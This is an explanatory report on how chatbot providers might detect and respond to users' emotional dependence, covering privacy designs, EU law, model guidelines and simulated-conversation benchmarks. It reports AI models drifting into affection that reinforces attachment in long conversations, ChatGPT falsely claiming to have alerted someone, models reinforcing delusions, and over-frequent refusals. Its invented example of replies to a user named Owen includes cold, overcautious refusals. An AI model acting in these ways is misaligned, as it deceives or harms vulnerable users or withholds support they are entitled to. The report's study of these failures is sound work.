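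None of these studies tested whether conversations can predict later harm. The Ash users completed their questionnaire before their first conversation, so the model was estimating symptoms they already had. Sehgal and colleagues measured symptoms over the previous two weeks and compared them with histories that often went back many months. Nguyen and colleagues looked for harm and the behaviours that might precede it in the same transcripts. Akpinar and colleagues write that linking their flags to users' outcomes requires separate research, and that nobody should use the flags to judge individual users.

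The closest evidence is the small survey by Suh and colleagues, in which wanting escape or company from AI predicted problematic use a year later. People reported their own motives in that study, and no detector was used. To show that a detector predicts harm, researchers would have to score people's conversations first and measure their well-being and reliance months later. They would also have to check whether the score improves on predictions from a few questions asked at the start, since asking is easier and does not require reading anyone's conversations.

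## Can a chatbot notice risk without profiling its users?

Dependence on a chatbot usually shows over weeks. One evening of confiding in it reveals little, but it is more worrying when someone confides every night for a month, cancels plans and stops mentioning friends. To notice that pattern, a provider seems to need a record of the person's emotional life. Keeping such a record is profiling, which means inferring and storing personal characteristics about an identified user.

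A provider cannot recognise a pattern in one person's use without some profiling, but it can choose how much information to store, who sees it and how long to keep it.

### Six designs compared

| Design | What the provider stores | Who can see it | For how long | Can it reveal a pattern over weeks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only the current conversation | Nothing beyond the chat itself | The model | Until the chat ends | Only if the person describes one |
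| Short-lived notes | A few sentences about earlier warning signs | The model, and staff with access | Days or weeks | Partly |
| Score on the account | A number or label | Any team with access to the account | Until the provider deletes it | Yes |
| Processing on the user's device | Nothing extra | The user, and anyone who can unlock the device | As long as the user likes | Yes, for use on that device |
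| Aggregate statistics | Totals with no link to a person | Researchers, sometimes the public | Indefinitely | Only for users as a group |
| Ask the user | The answer, if the user agrees | The user and the model | As long as the user likes | Yes, if the user sees it and says so |

Judging only the current conversation is the least intrusive automatic method, but it misses many signs of risk. Without access to earlier chats, a model would treat "Should I go to my sister's tonight or stay in and talk to you?" as an ordinary question, even if the person had stayed in for the past nine evenings. The privacy gain is also smaller than it seems, because the provider usually keeps the chat history anyway, but this method does avoid creating a second record that gathers the most sensitive parts in one place.

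Short-lived notes need a stated time limit, and some products have one. If users let OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, remember the pages they visit, OpenAI deletes its summaries of those pages within seven days and tries to filter out medical records. Seven days would be too short for detecting dependence, because notes that expire after a week cannot show whether a user has had one bad week or many.

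A score can cover months while storing almost nothing. Suppose a provider updates it once a week:

new score = 0.5 × old score + number of warning signs this week

Someone who shows two signs every week approaches a score of 4, while someone who shows them in only one week drops to about 0.1 after four quiet weeks. The provider doesn't need the old messages for this and could delete them. But a score is the easiest record to misuse. Any team can sort users by it, and it is hard to dispute because nobody can tell from a score of 3.5 that half of it came from the love scenes in a user's novel.

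A phone could instead keep the count itself and show it only to the owner. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider would still receive the messages, so this would keep the inference about the user private but not the conversation. The count would also leave out chats on a laptop, and a controlling partner with the phone's passcode could read it.

Aggregate statistics help a company correct its model, but they can't help any one user. OpenAI has AI judges review millions of conversations for failures and explain what went wrong. Bauschard's *OpenAI Just Told Us How Much They Know About All of US* treats the company's published rates of mental distress as evidence of how much it can learn about people. That concern is reasonable, because software must read each conversation before anyone can add up the results. Privacy depends on the company then discarding the link to each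 person, and users have to trust that it does.

A chatbot has to infer the least about its users if it asks them directly. It could ask once a month whether they are happy with how much they use it. This would miss people who deny a problem, but detectors miss people too.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI's post *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes safety summaries, which are brief, factual notes about earlier signs of risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and they are kept only for a short time. Suppose someone tells ChatGPT on Monday that they want to die, and on Thursday opens a new chat to ask about the safe dose of a medicine. The second question looks routine on its own, but with a summary of Monday's conversation, ChatGPT can withhold details, try to calm the situation or direct the person to help.

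The summaries cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time, uses them only for serious safety concerns, and does not intend them as general memory or personalisation. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier context might matter and how long the model should take it into account. OpenAI may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, but does not mention emotional reliance.

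The post gives no retention period and describes no way for users to read, correct or delete a summary. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, turning off memory or personalisation does not disable safety features that use earlier context. *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the same of temporary chats, which stay out of a user's history. Users have more control over ordinary memory. If they stop ChatGPT from referring to past chats, OpenAI schedules what it has remembered from those chats for deletion within 30 days.

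Someone planning suicide might use an off switch, which is a good reason not to offer one, but people should still know how long a note about them will last.

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations. The table shows how much more often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
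| Across conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The second row applies to the summaries, which carry information from one conversation to another. OpenAI does not give the starting rates or say whether the gains are relative. If they are, a 39% gain would raise a safe-response rate of 50% to about 70%, but a rate of 20% only to about 28%. OpenAI ran the tests internally and made them deliberately difficult, so the results do not show how often ChatGPT now responds well to real people or whether anyone is safer.

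In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. Assuming accurate summaries scored 5, about a third contained errors if the rest all scored 3, or about one in six if the rest all scored 1. The factuality score matters more because an error could make ChatGPT guarded with a victim. For example, a summary might record that a user threatened her brother when he had threatened her.

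In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, so the summaries seem to do little harm to everyday quality. OpenAI did not publish how often the system writes summaries about users who were never at risk, such as crime novelists.

### Notes about emotional reliance

Reliance seems well suited to this method because it develops across conversations. It is much less urgent than suicide risk, though, so a provider has time to ask permission before keeping a note. A missed sign of suicide risk can lead to death within hours, which may justify a note that the person cannot refuse.

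Keeping the notes rare would also be harder. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that heightened attachment was about as common as explicit signs of suicidal planning, but milder reliance is probably far more common. With a low threshold, ChatGPT would soon be keeping notes on many people who simply enjoy its company. Most flags would probably be wrong even with a high threshold.

Letting users opt in seems reasonable. Someone trying to use a chatbot less could ask it to remember that goal for a month, and could read or delete the note at any time. This wouldn't reach people who don't see their use as a problem. Providers can still do a good deal for them without identifying who is at risk, for instance by making the chatbot less sycophantic and not guilt-tripping any user who wants to leave.

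### Human review of flagged chats

Some flags lead to a person reading the conversation, a fairly recent practice for emotional harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025, OpenAI's investigators looked for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations but were not yet searching for self-harm or psychological distress.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes its review process as of April 2026. Automated systems flag a conversation or account, and trained staff read the exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. They can dismiss or escalate the case, or ban the user. OpenAI notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. In its August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. In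 cases of acute distress, reviewers may instead help decide whether to alert a teenager's parents or, through the feature described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a person an adult user has nominated.

Reviewers can catch a classifier's mistakes, but there aren't enough reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the millions of messages it has to search. One member, Sarah, used to feel that her job was reading people's diaries.

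OpenAI's 2025 estimate implied that about 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. A reviewer working 35 hours a week and spending five minutes on each person could cover 420 people, so reading one conversation from each person would take about 2,900 full-time reviewers, even with no false positives.

People may also not know that anyone reads their chats. Separately from safety review, OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that these contractors may see whole conversations. They don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that they can see a summary of the user's memories, which sometimes indicates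 where the person may live. Removing usernames does little to protect someone who has described their town, job and divorce.

The same contractors train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human, so their reading of chats may benefit heavy users in particular. According to Constantin, Anthropic also has people review chats to improve its models, but only for users who switch on a setting. Asking for consent answers much of the objection to reading chats for training, but it would work less well for safety review because the people most at risk could decline.

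### Health inferences under the GDPR

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), software that evaluates a person's health or behaviour is profiling that person, even if it stores no lasting profile. The GDPR also treats health data as a special category, which companies may process only under limited exceptions, such as explicit consent.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the category of sensitive data broadly. In 2022 it held that data can be sensitive even if they reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly. In 2024 it held that an online order for pharmacy medicines is health data, even though the buyer may want them for someone else. A note that a user may be suicidal is therefore almost certainly health data. The status of a label for emotional dependence is less clear, because the main diagnostic manuals don't recognise chatbot addiction. But a provider that uses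 the label as a warning sign of poor mental health would struggle to argue that it is unrelated to health.

Explicit consent is the obvious exception to use for notes about dependence. It is harder to find an exception for notes about suicide risk. The GDPR allows a company to process health data to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting. That fits an unconscious patient better than a distressed person typing to a chatbot. A feature that users cannot turn off probably needs another basis, such as a law that serves a substantial public interest. OpenAI's post on safety summaries does not name one.

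Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects. A gentler reply probably doesn't have such an effect, but an automatic ban or a message to someone's family might. The rule doesn't apply when a person genuinely reviews the decision, so it can encourage providers to have staff read chats, which users object to. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same could be true of a dependence score that a provider sold to an insurer.

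Companies must also inform people about who will receive their data. Constantin describes a September 2025 Court ruling that this duty applies when a company collects the data, whether or not the recipient could identify anyone. Hiding usernames from reviewers therefore does not remove OpenAI's duty to inform users.

### The EU AI Act and text chatbots

The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition barely affect text chatbots. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. The European Commission's guidelines confirm that the ban does not cover inferences from written text.

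The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition don't cover a classifier that reads the typed words "I can't do this any more", but they do cover software that infers despair from the tremor in a speaker's voice. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and classes it as high-risk elsewhere. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that detects customers' emotions from keystrokes or voice messages, which the ban does not cover. A university that gave its students a voice companion would have less freedom to infer their emotions. The guidelines interpret the exceptions narrowly and exclude general monitoring of stress or burnout.

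Two European data protection bodies took a stricter view in a joint opinion on the AI Act. They called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and wanted it banned, with exceptions for purposes such as health and research. In 2022 the Hungarian regulator used the GDPR to order Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings, without explicitly classing the recordings as biometric data. The case illustrates the Future of Privacy Forum's point that a system outside the AI Act's bans may still be unlawful under the GDPR. However, it did not involve a text chatbot, and no European regulator appears to have ruled on a detector for emotional dependence.

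Another part of the Act restricts what a company can do once it knows someone is vulnerable. It bans AI that exploits a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The list does not include loneliness or attachment. The ban would cover a teenager and probably an adult with a long-term mental illness, but it might not cover a lonely widower who is healthy and has enough money.

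A separate ban on manipulative techniques would give him some protection. According to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers*, the prohibited practices include AI-enabled "dark patterns" that manipulate users into substantial financial commitments, though the EU's guidelines are not legally binding. None of these bans requires providers to look for dependence, but China requires some providers to identify it.

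### Advertising, pricing and retention

A company that knows which users depend on its chatbot can tell who is least likely to leave. It could charge those people more, reserve discounts for less attached customers, or offer upgrades when users seem lonely. There is no public evidence that any provider uses a dependence score this way. A company might not need one, since a model that predicts which subscribers will cancel could identify many of the same people as the least likely to do so. Rules should therefore cover how a company uses such predictions, whatever it calls them.

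Advertising raises a similar problem. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the current conversation, past chats and memory can all shape which ads a user sees, while advertisers receive only aggregate figures. OpenAI does not allow ads near sensitive topics such as mental health, but this rule governs only where an ad appears. It does not by itself prevent a message about loneliness on Monday from influencing the ad beside a recipe on Tuesday.

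OpenAI's stated limits on safety summaries should rule out using them for advertising, but outsiders cannot check whether the company follows those limits. A stronger safeguard would be to store the summaries where the advertising, pricing and growth teams cannot reach them, and to let an independent auditor inspect the access records.

### The risk that people stop confiding

Monitoring could also make people less willing to say how they feel, and they already have reasons to be cautious. Smith (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that a lawsuit could force the company to hand over users' most sensitive conversations. OpenAI says the New York Times, which is suing it, initially demanded 1.4 billion private conversations and later narrowed the request to a random sample of 20 million. Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch* describes a 2025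 court order that made OpenAI keep even deleted chats. A court could therefore override a promise to delete notes after a month.

Quartz found some users already wary, but no study appears to have measured how much monitoring reduces disclosure. Even a modest effect could matter. Suppose 60% of suicidal users tell a chatbot how they feel and a detector catches 90% of those, so the provider notices 54% of all suicidal users. If news of the monitoring cut disclosure to 50%, the provider would notice only 45%, the same as if disclosure had stayed at 60% and the detector caught only 75%. The people who stayed silent would also lose any comfort or referral the chatbot might have given them.

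Sophie Rottenberg, whose death NPR reported, confided her suicidal thoughts only to ChatGPT. If she had expected ChatGPT to alert someone, she might have got help sooner or told nobody.

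## What should a model say to someone who relies on it too much?

OpenAI and Anthropic broadly agree on how a chatbot should reply when it has some reason to think a user depends on it. Both want the reply to be friendly, to leave decisions to the user, and to avoid presenting the chatbot as a substitute for other people. In simulated conversations, recent models handle vulnerable users much better than models from 2024 and early 2025 did. But these tests grade only the replies and don't measure how those replies affect people.

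### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with detailed guides that describe good and bad replies in sensitive conversations. Its guide to emotional reliance, which OpenAI summarised in October 2025, distinguishes healthy engagement from signs of an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of someone's relationships, well-being or obligations. By this standard, a person who tells ChatGPT about work every evening is no cause for concern unless they do something like skip work to talk to it.

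The company also published a sample reply to a user who prefers talking to AI. ChatGPT thanks the user, says it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations easier. The question is the most useful part, because the answer might be shyness, a cruel partner or a fear of being judged, and each calls for different help. ChatGPT's offer to be there "anytime" fits less well, because constant availability is one reason a chatbot can seem easier than a friend.

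OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes the broader rules it wants its models to follow. In 2025, OpenAI added an explicit aim that models should support and respect users' real-world relationships. In a later post about the Spec, it also cited a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Two of them bear directly on reliance. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

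These values can conflict when someone seems content with a habit that may be hurting them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI says it does not want a model to pursue immediate approval or to decide privately what someone "really" wants. The model may point out, for example, that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Applied to reliance, this would let ChatGPT ask a man whether he will regret missing his friend's birthday to chat, but not start giving him dull answers on the theory that he would thank it later.

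The new Spec also has a section on using memories and earlier conversations. Mowshowitz summarises it as telling the model to adapt to a user's history without overgeneralising from it, so the model should not treat someone as lonely in every later chat because they were lonely one Sunday. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledges its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

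Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants from its model. It treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude doesn't need to teach them. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

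Both companies therefore appeal to what a person would think on reflection. Anthropic uses this idea to judge whether reliance is healthy, so Claude has to estimate what the person would endorse. OpenAI has ChatGPT help the person reflect and warns it against acting on its own estimate. The difference would matter most with a user who says he is happy but has plainly stopped seeing anyone. In practice it may be small, since the constitution has Claude keep supporting him.

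Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action and contrasts them with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. He regrets that OpenAI removed or played down passages about kindness and loving humanity when it retired what it called style guidance. Tone matters for a dependent user because two replies can follow the same rule and only one may feel like a rejection. However, OpenAI still lists care as a value, so the change does not show that its models have become colder.

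Neither approach transfers easily to companion apps. Forbidding Replika or Character.AI from ever encouraging a bond would remove much of what their customers came for. A more workable rule would let the app express affection but not disparage the user's friends or ask the user to stay.

### What OpenAI's tests of replies measured

OpenAI reported three results for emotional reliance when it updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, in October 2025.

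| Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations, graded automatically | The previous GPT-5 | 97% of replies complied with OpenAI's guidance, up from 50% |
| Difficult conversations, graded by clinicians (n = 507) | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired answers |
| Recent real use, estimated | The August version of GPT-5 | About 80% fewer replies that fell short of the guidance |

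These models are now old, but the results help explain what such scores mean. The automated test implies that failures fell from 50% to 3%, a much larger drop than the clinicians found, but the two comparisons used different older models, so they need not match. The clinicians' figure is also only a relative drop, so we can't tell from it how often either model failed. If GPT-4o had given an undesired answer in 40% of those conversations, the new model would still have done so in about 23%.

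Clinicians agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases across reliance, suicide and other mental health topics. Two clinicians guessing at random would have agreed 50% of the time if each had rated half the replies undesirable, so the clinicians shared some standard. A score of 97% therefore means that an automated grader found the replies almost always followed OpenAI's written guidance, not that 97% of clinicians would have approved.

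OpenAI's safety test for reliance also checks for only one kind of mistake. In an addendum to GPT-5's system card, the document a company publishes about a model's testing, OpenAI explains that the test looks for content its policies disallow because it encourages unhealthy dependence or attachment. A brusque reply telling a lonely person to go and find some friends might contain no such content and pass, so the test is better suited to catching replies that are too intimate than ones that are too cold.

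More recent system cards show progress on voice, which matters because some of ChatGPT's most emotional users speak to it. On prompts written to provoke unsafe replies, OpenAI scored its GPT-Live-1 voice model at 0.91 out of 1 for emotional reliance, compared with 0.72 for Advanced Voice Mode. The smaller version improved from 0.72 to 0.89. On self-harm, the larger model's score rose from 0.72 to 0.98. That model now scores lower on reliance than on self-harm, perhaps because it is harder to say exactly where friendliness becomes a problem. OpenAI warns that results on such prompts do not indicate how safe the models are in ordinary use.

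Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model's mental health results were comparable to those of its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. This is evidence that the newer model did not get worse, but mental health is a broader category than reliance, and the comparison does not show how well either model responds to a dependent user.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark, made with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, that includes conversations about everyday stress and difficult relationships. Most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies. The broader range is useful because a person can become dependent on a chatbot over many ordinary conversations, without an emergency.

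### Why long conversations matter most

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where parts of a model's safety training may degrade. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned wanting to die, then give an unsafe answer many messages later.

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Suppose a user jokingly calls the chatbot "love" and it plays along. When the user later says that nobody else understands them, the chatbot is replying in a conversation where it has already played their partner. Through a series of small steps, the model can end up giving a reply it would have refused to give at the start.

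*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney et al., 2026), a benchmark for this kind of drift, cites research finding that conversations about a model's own nature and disclosures from emotionally vulnerable people move models away from their usual assistant character. Both are common in affective use, so the people who most need the safeguards may also be the most likely to weaken them.

Heavy users also give a model more chances to fail. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a harmful reply in any long conversation, independently of the others. Someone who has one such conversation a month has a 5% chance of encountering a harmful reply that month. For someone who has one every day for 30 days, the chance is

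1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

The real rate could be much lower, and failures probably aren't independent. But a safeguard that works in most conversations can still fail for many of the heaviest users.

OpenAI has responded partly by making its tests longer. According to the GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI's offline tests typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. The new model therefore has to recover from a conversation that has gone wrong, which is harder than behaving well from the start. OpenAI also began moving sensitive conversations that start with other models to safer ones.

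By October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, chosen because they were likely to cause failures. That figure does not show whether a model that has spent weeks as someone's confidant can still encourage them to see a friend. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's system card for an October update, goes further in testing crises by including mental health tests with simulated users who are designed to be difficult.

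### CoMPASS and other simulated conversations

Singh and colleagues tested eight models that consumers could use for free in April 2026. They had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, play four people, including Ray, a recently widowed retiree looking for something to do. Every conversation began with an ordinary topic and lasted up to 12 exchanges.

Depending on the condition, the simulated person increasingly treated the chatbot as human, grew attached to it, or handed decisions to it and used it in place of other people. In a fourth condition they did all three, and in a control condition they did none. Five repetitions of each combination of 8 models, 4 people and 5 conditions gave 800 conversations.

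Two language models scored each reply on seven signs, such as whether the chatbot returned affectionate language or accepted a role as a substitute for people. A score of 0 means the reply maintained a boundary, 1 that it was neutral, 2 that it mildly reinforced the behaviour and 3 that it actively reinforced it. The table shows the main judge's results. The last column gives the average change per turn in the attachment score when the person escalated in all three ways.

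| Model | Average score in all conditions | Change in attachment score per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | +0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | +0.31 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 | +0.32 |
| Grok, older fast version | 0.99 | +0.23 |

The Claude models and GPT-5 held steady over 12 turns, so drift is not inevitable in conversations of that length. The Gemini and Grok models became more affectionate as the person did. By the tenth turn of one conversation, Gemini 3 Flash was telling Ray that he was never "gone" from its perspective. Whatever their size, models scored much closer to others from the same company than to those from other companies. Singh and colleagues infer that companies' training choices matter more than scale. If so, a company could correct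 the problem.

The sizes of the differences between models are less certain than their ranking. Claude Sonnet 4 was both the main judge and the simulated user, so it could have favoured replies in the style of other Claude models. The second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98), so favouritism probably doesn't explain the order. But the highest average score was 7.1 times the lowest when Claude Sonnet 4 judged and only 2.4 times when GPT-5.2 did. The judges also disagreed on 10 of the 24 main comparisons between a single kind of escalation and the control condition, mostly because GPT-5.2 rarely gave a 0.

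A lower score is not always better for the user either. Conversations with Claude Haiku almost always ended early because the model had refused so often that further escalation would have been implausible. The scale does not distinguish a kind refusal from a cold one. A real person might have felt relieved, called a friend, or opened another app, and the simulation cannot show which.

Other multi-turn tests focus on crises or cover well-being more broadly. Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published one in August 2026 that covered 77 model versions and more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users. Over 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the 14 behaviours it scored. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

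That is a large improvement on the models involved in many of the known severe cases. The remaining failures often occurred when a model treated a request as a practical or creative task, for example by helping with a story that seemed to be about the user's own suicide. Transluce found that the consumer apps were not generally safer than the versions developers use, apart from their banners listing sources of help.

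In Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues' *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ten models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. The models tended to be good at emotional support but weak at supporting people's own learning and agency, so a chatbot can comfort someone well and still do little to help them manage without it.

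Models still have difficulty with subtle signs. Mpathic, a company that tests AI in sensitive conversations, had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the six models tested generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases. Emotional reliance is usually ambiguous, since few people say they have become dependent.

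All four tests used simulated people, so they couldn't measure how a model's replies affect someone's friendships or how that person feels the next day. The tests can show that one model flatters a lonely user more than another does, but researchers would have to follow real users over time to learn whether the replies make them lonelier.

### One user at four stages

In this invented example, Owen, a 46-year-old night porter, began talking to an assistant chatbot after his divorce. The replies below illustrate the published guidance, but nobody has tested them on patients.

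| Stage | A fitting reply | An overreaction | An underreaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary warmth.** Owen says he looks forward to describing his shift. | "Good to hear. What was tonight's strangest request?" | "Remember that I am only an AI. Have you considered therapy?" | "I've been waiting all day. I missed you." |
| **Friends being dropped.** He has put off his friend Pete again because chatting is easier. | "It probably is easier. What makes an evening with Pete hard work at the moment?" | "You are isolating yourself. I won't chat until you have called him." | "I'm glad you chose me. I'll never let you down the way people do." |
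| **Distress when away.** The app was down overnight, and he shook and could not sleep. | "That sounds awful, and the app may go down again. Shall we plan what you'd do next time, and who you could ring? A doctor could help with the panic, too." | "This attachment is unhealthy. I'll keep my answers short from now on." | "I'm back now, and I won't leave you again." |
| **Acute danger.** He intends to kill himself tonight and has told nobody else. | "I'm glad you told me. Please call emergency services or a crisis line now, and move away from anything you might use. Can Pete come over? I can help you word the message." | "I can't discuss this. Here is a number," followed by silence. | "You can tell me anything. It will stay between us." |

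At the first stage, nothing needs fixing, but the chatbot could create a problem by claiming feelings that invite Owen to look after it. The claim is also false, because a chatbot does not spend the day waiting for anyone.

The second reply refers to something Owen has said, so the model needs no stored record of his habits. It also allows for Owen having a good reason. If Pete drinks heavily and Owen is trying to stop drinking, putting Pete off may be sensible, and the model could help Owen think of someone else to see. If Owen says he is content as he is, the model should accept that for now and return to the subject only if something changes.

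This reply would do little harm if the model had misjudged him, which matters because most flags for rare conditions are wrong. If he has just grown bored of Pete, he can answer the question in a sentence, whereas a diagnosis of isolation or a refusal to talk would be much harder to dismiss.

By the third stage, Owen has described a problem that he probably wants solved. The model should tell him that the service can fail and suggest something he can do when it does. It should not promise never to leave, because that would calm him that night but make the next outage worse.

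When a user is in acute danger, the model should stop exploring and be direct. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refer people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. Owen also needs a person who can reach him, and a tool such as Trusted Contact may help if talking is not enough. The chatbot should keep talking to him while he gets help, but it must not falsely claim to have alerted anyone, as ChatGPT did with Allan Brooks.

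### Coldness, repeated referrals and lectures

Boles reports that users grieved after sudden changes to Replika and ChatGPT, and this is the clearest evidence about the effects of coldness. A model that turned distant as soon as it detected dependence could cause the same grief in a single user, when they were least able to cope with it.

A consistently reserved chatbot seems easier to accept. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people came to like the more distant chatbots more over the month, although those who said goodbye to the coldest version were the most likely to feel worse afterwards. A provider would do better to make the model moderately warm with everyone from the start. When a user shows signs of dependence, it would do better to change what the model says about other people and keep its tone the same.

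Referrals can fail because the person has already tried what the chatbot suggests. Sophie Rottenberg, for example, already had a therapist. Someone in that position would learn nothing new from being asked "have you considered speaking to a professional?" every night, and might feel ignored. Asking what went wrong with their last therapist, or what they are afraid to tell a therapist, could lead to a referral they would use. In an emergency, the chatbot should repeat the referral anyway.

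Evidence about lecturing is more indirect. OpenAI (2025) asked its models to use a "non-moralizing, non-lecturing manner" when discouraging people from involvement in extremist groups. The same approach makes sense for someone who is ashamed of how much they talk to a chatbot, because a lecture gives them a reason to hide it. People also became more inclined to quit companion apps when the chatbot replied forcefully to their goodbyes. Those replies tried to keep the user talking, so the result may not apply to lectures about talking too much. If it does, lectures from a careful chatbot could drive its most dependent users to one that tries to keep them talking.

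## Do reminders, time limits and outside contacts help?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether break reminders, time limits or alerts to a friend make people less dependent on a chatbot. Research on gambling and social media suggests that pop-up reminders change little and that limits reduce use only if people can't easily dismiss them. Contact from another person looks more promising.

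| Measure | Where it is in use | Intended effect | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | ChatGPT; companion apps in China | Shorter sessions | Pop-ups in online gambling |
| Notice that the chatbot is not a person | Companion apps in China and parts of the United States | Less confusion and attachment | AI labels on single messages |
| Usage dashboard | Phones; some reports to parents | Awareness of time spent | Feedback to heavy gamblers |
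| Time limit | Phones; some services for minors | Less use overall | Limits on gambling, social media and games |
| Routing to another model | ChatGPT | Safer replies in sensitive conversations | Tests of the replies only |
| Age prediction | ChatGPT | Protections for teenagers who don't give their real age | No published test of its effect on users |
| Alert to a chosen person | ChatGPT | Human help in a crisis | Support from adults whom suicidal teenagers nominated |

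### Break reminders

OpenAI says ChatGPT may suggest a break after extended use "in some situations", but doesn't say how long a session has to be. Chinese law requires a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and several US states require one every three hours.

Thresholds this high would miss much of the use that worries researchers. The heaviest user in the month-long ChatGPT trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day. In the survey by Buck and Maheux, young adults at risk of psychosis stood out for using chatbots several times a day, not for long sessions. Someone who opens an app twelve times a day for 20 minutes each time may never see a reminder despite four hours of use, while someone who spends a single Sunday on an adventure story will. A reminder based on the day's total would reach the first person but would also interrupt more people who are content.

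The nearest test of such reminders comes from online slot machines. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) studied a message that appeared after 1,000 games in a row. When the message only stated the number of games and asked whether to continue, 0.67% of players stopped. When it also said that few people play that long and that a break often helps, 1.39% stopped. The fuller message roughly doubled the share who stopped, but that amounts to about one more player in 140.

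A break reminder might do even less on a companion app. Stopping saves a gambler money, but a lonely person who closes the app may lose the only company they have that evening. However, a chatbot could ask what the person had planned for the evening, which might work better than a standard message. The gambling study measured only whether people stopped at once, not whether they played less that week.

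### Notices that the chatbot is not a person

An opinion article in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations that the user is talking to an AI with clear limits. Reminders make most sense for people who have lost track of what they are talking to, but the wording may not address their mistake. Almost half of the delusions that Morrin and colleagues identified involved a belief that the AI was conscious, and someone who believes that about ChatGPT already accepts that it isn't human.

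Most attached users probably also know what they are attached to. Sharma and colleagues found that people with a strong attachment were usually attached to Claude itself, not to a character they had invented. Tech Policy Press points to the ELIZA effect, which researchers first observed in 1966. People attribute emotions and empathy to a machine even when they know it is one, so disclosure alone does little to reduce emotional risk.

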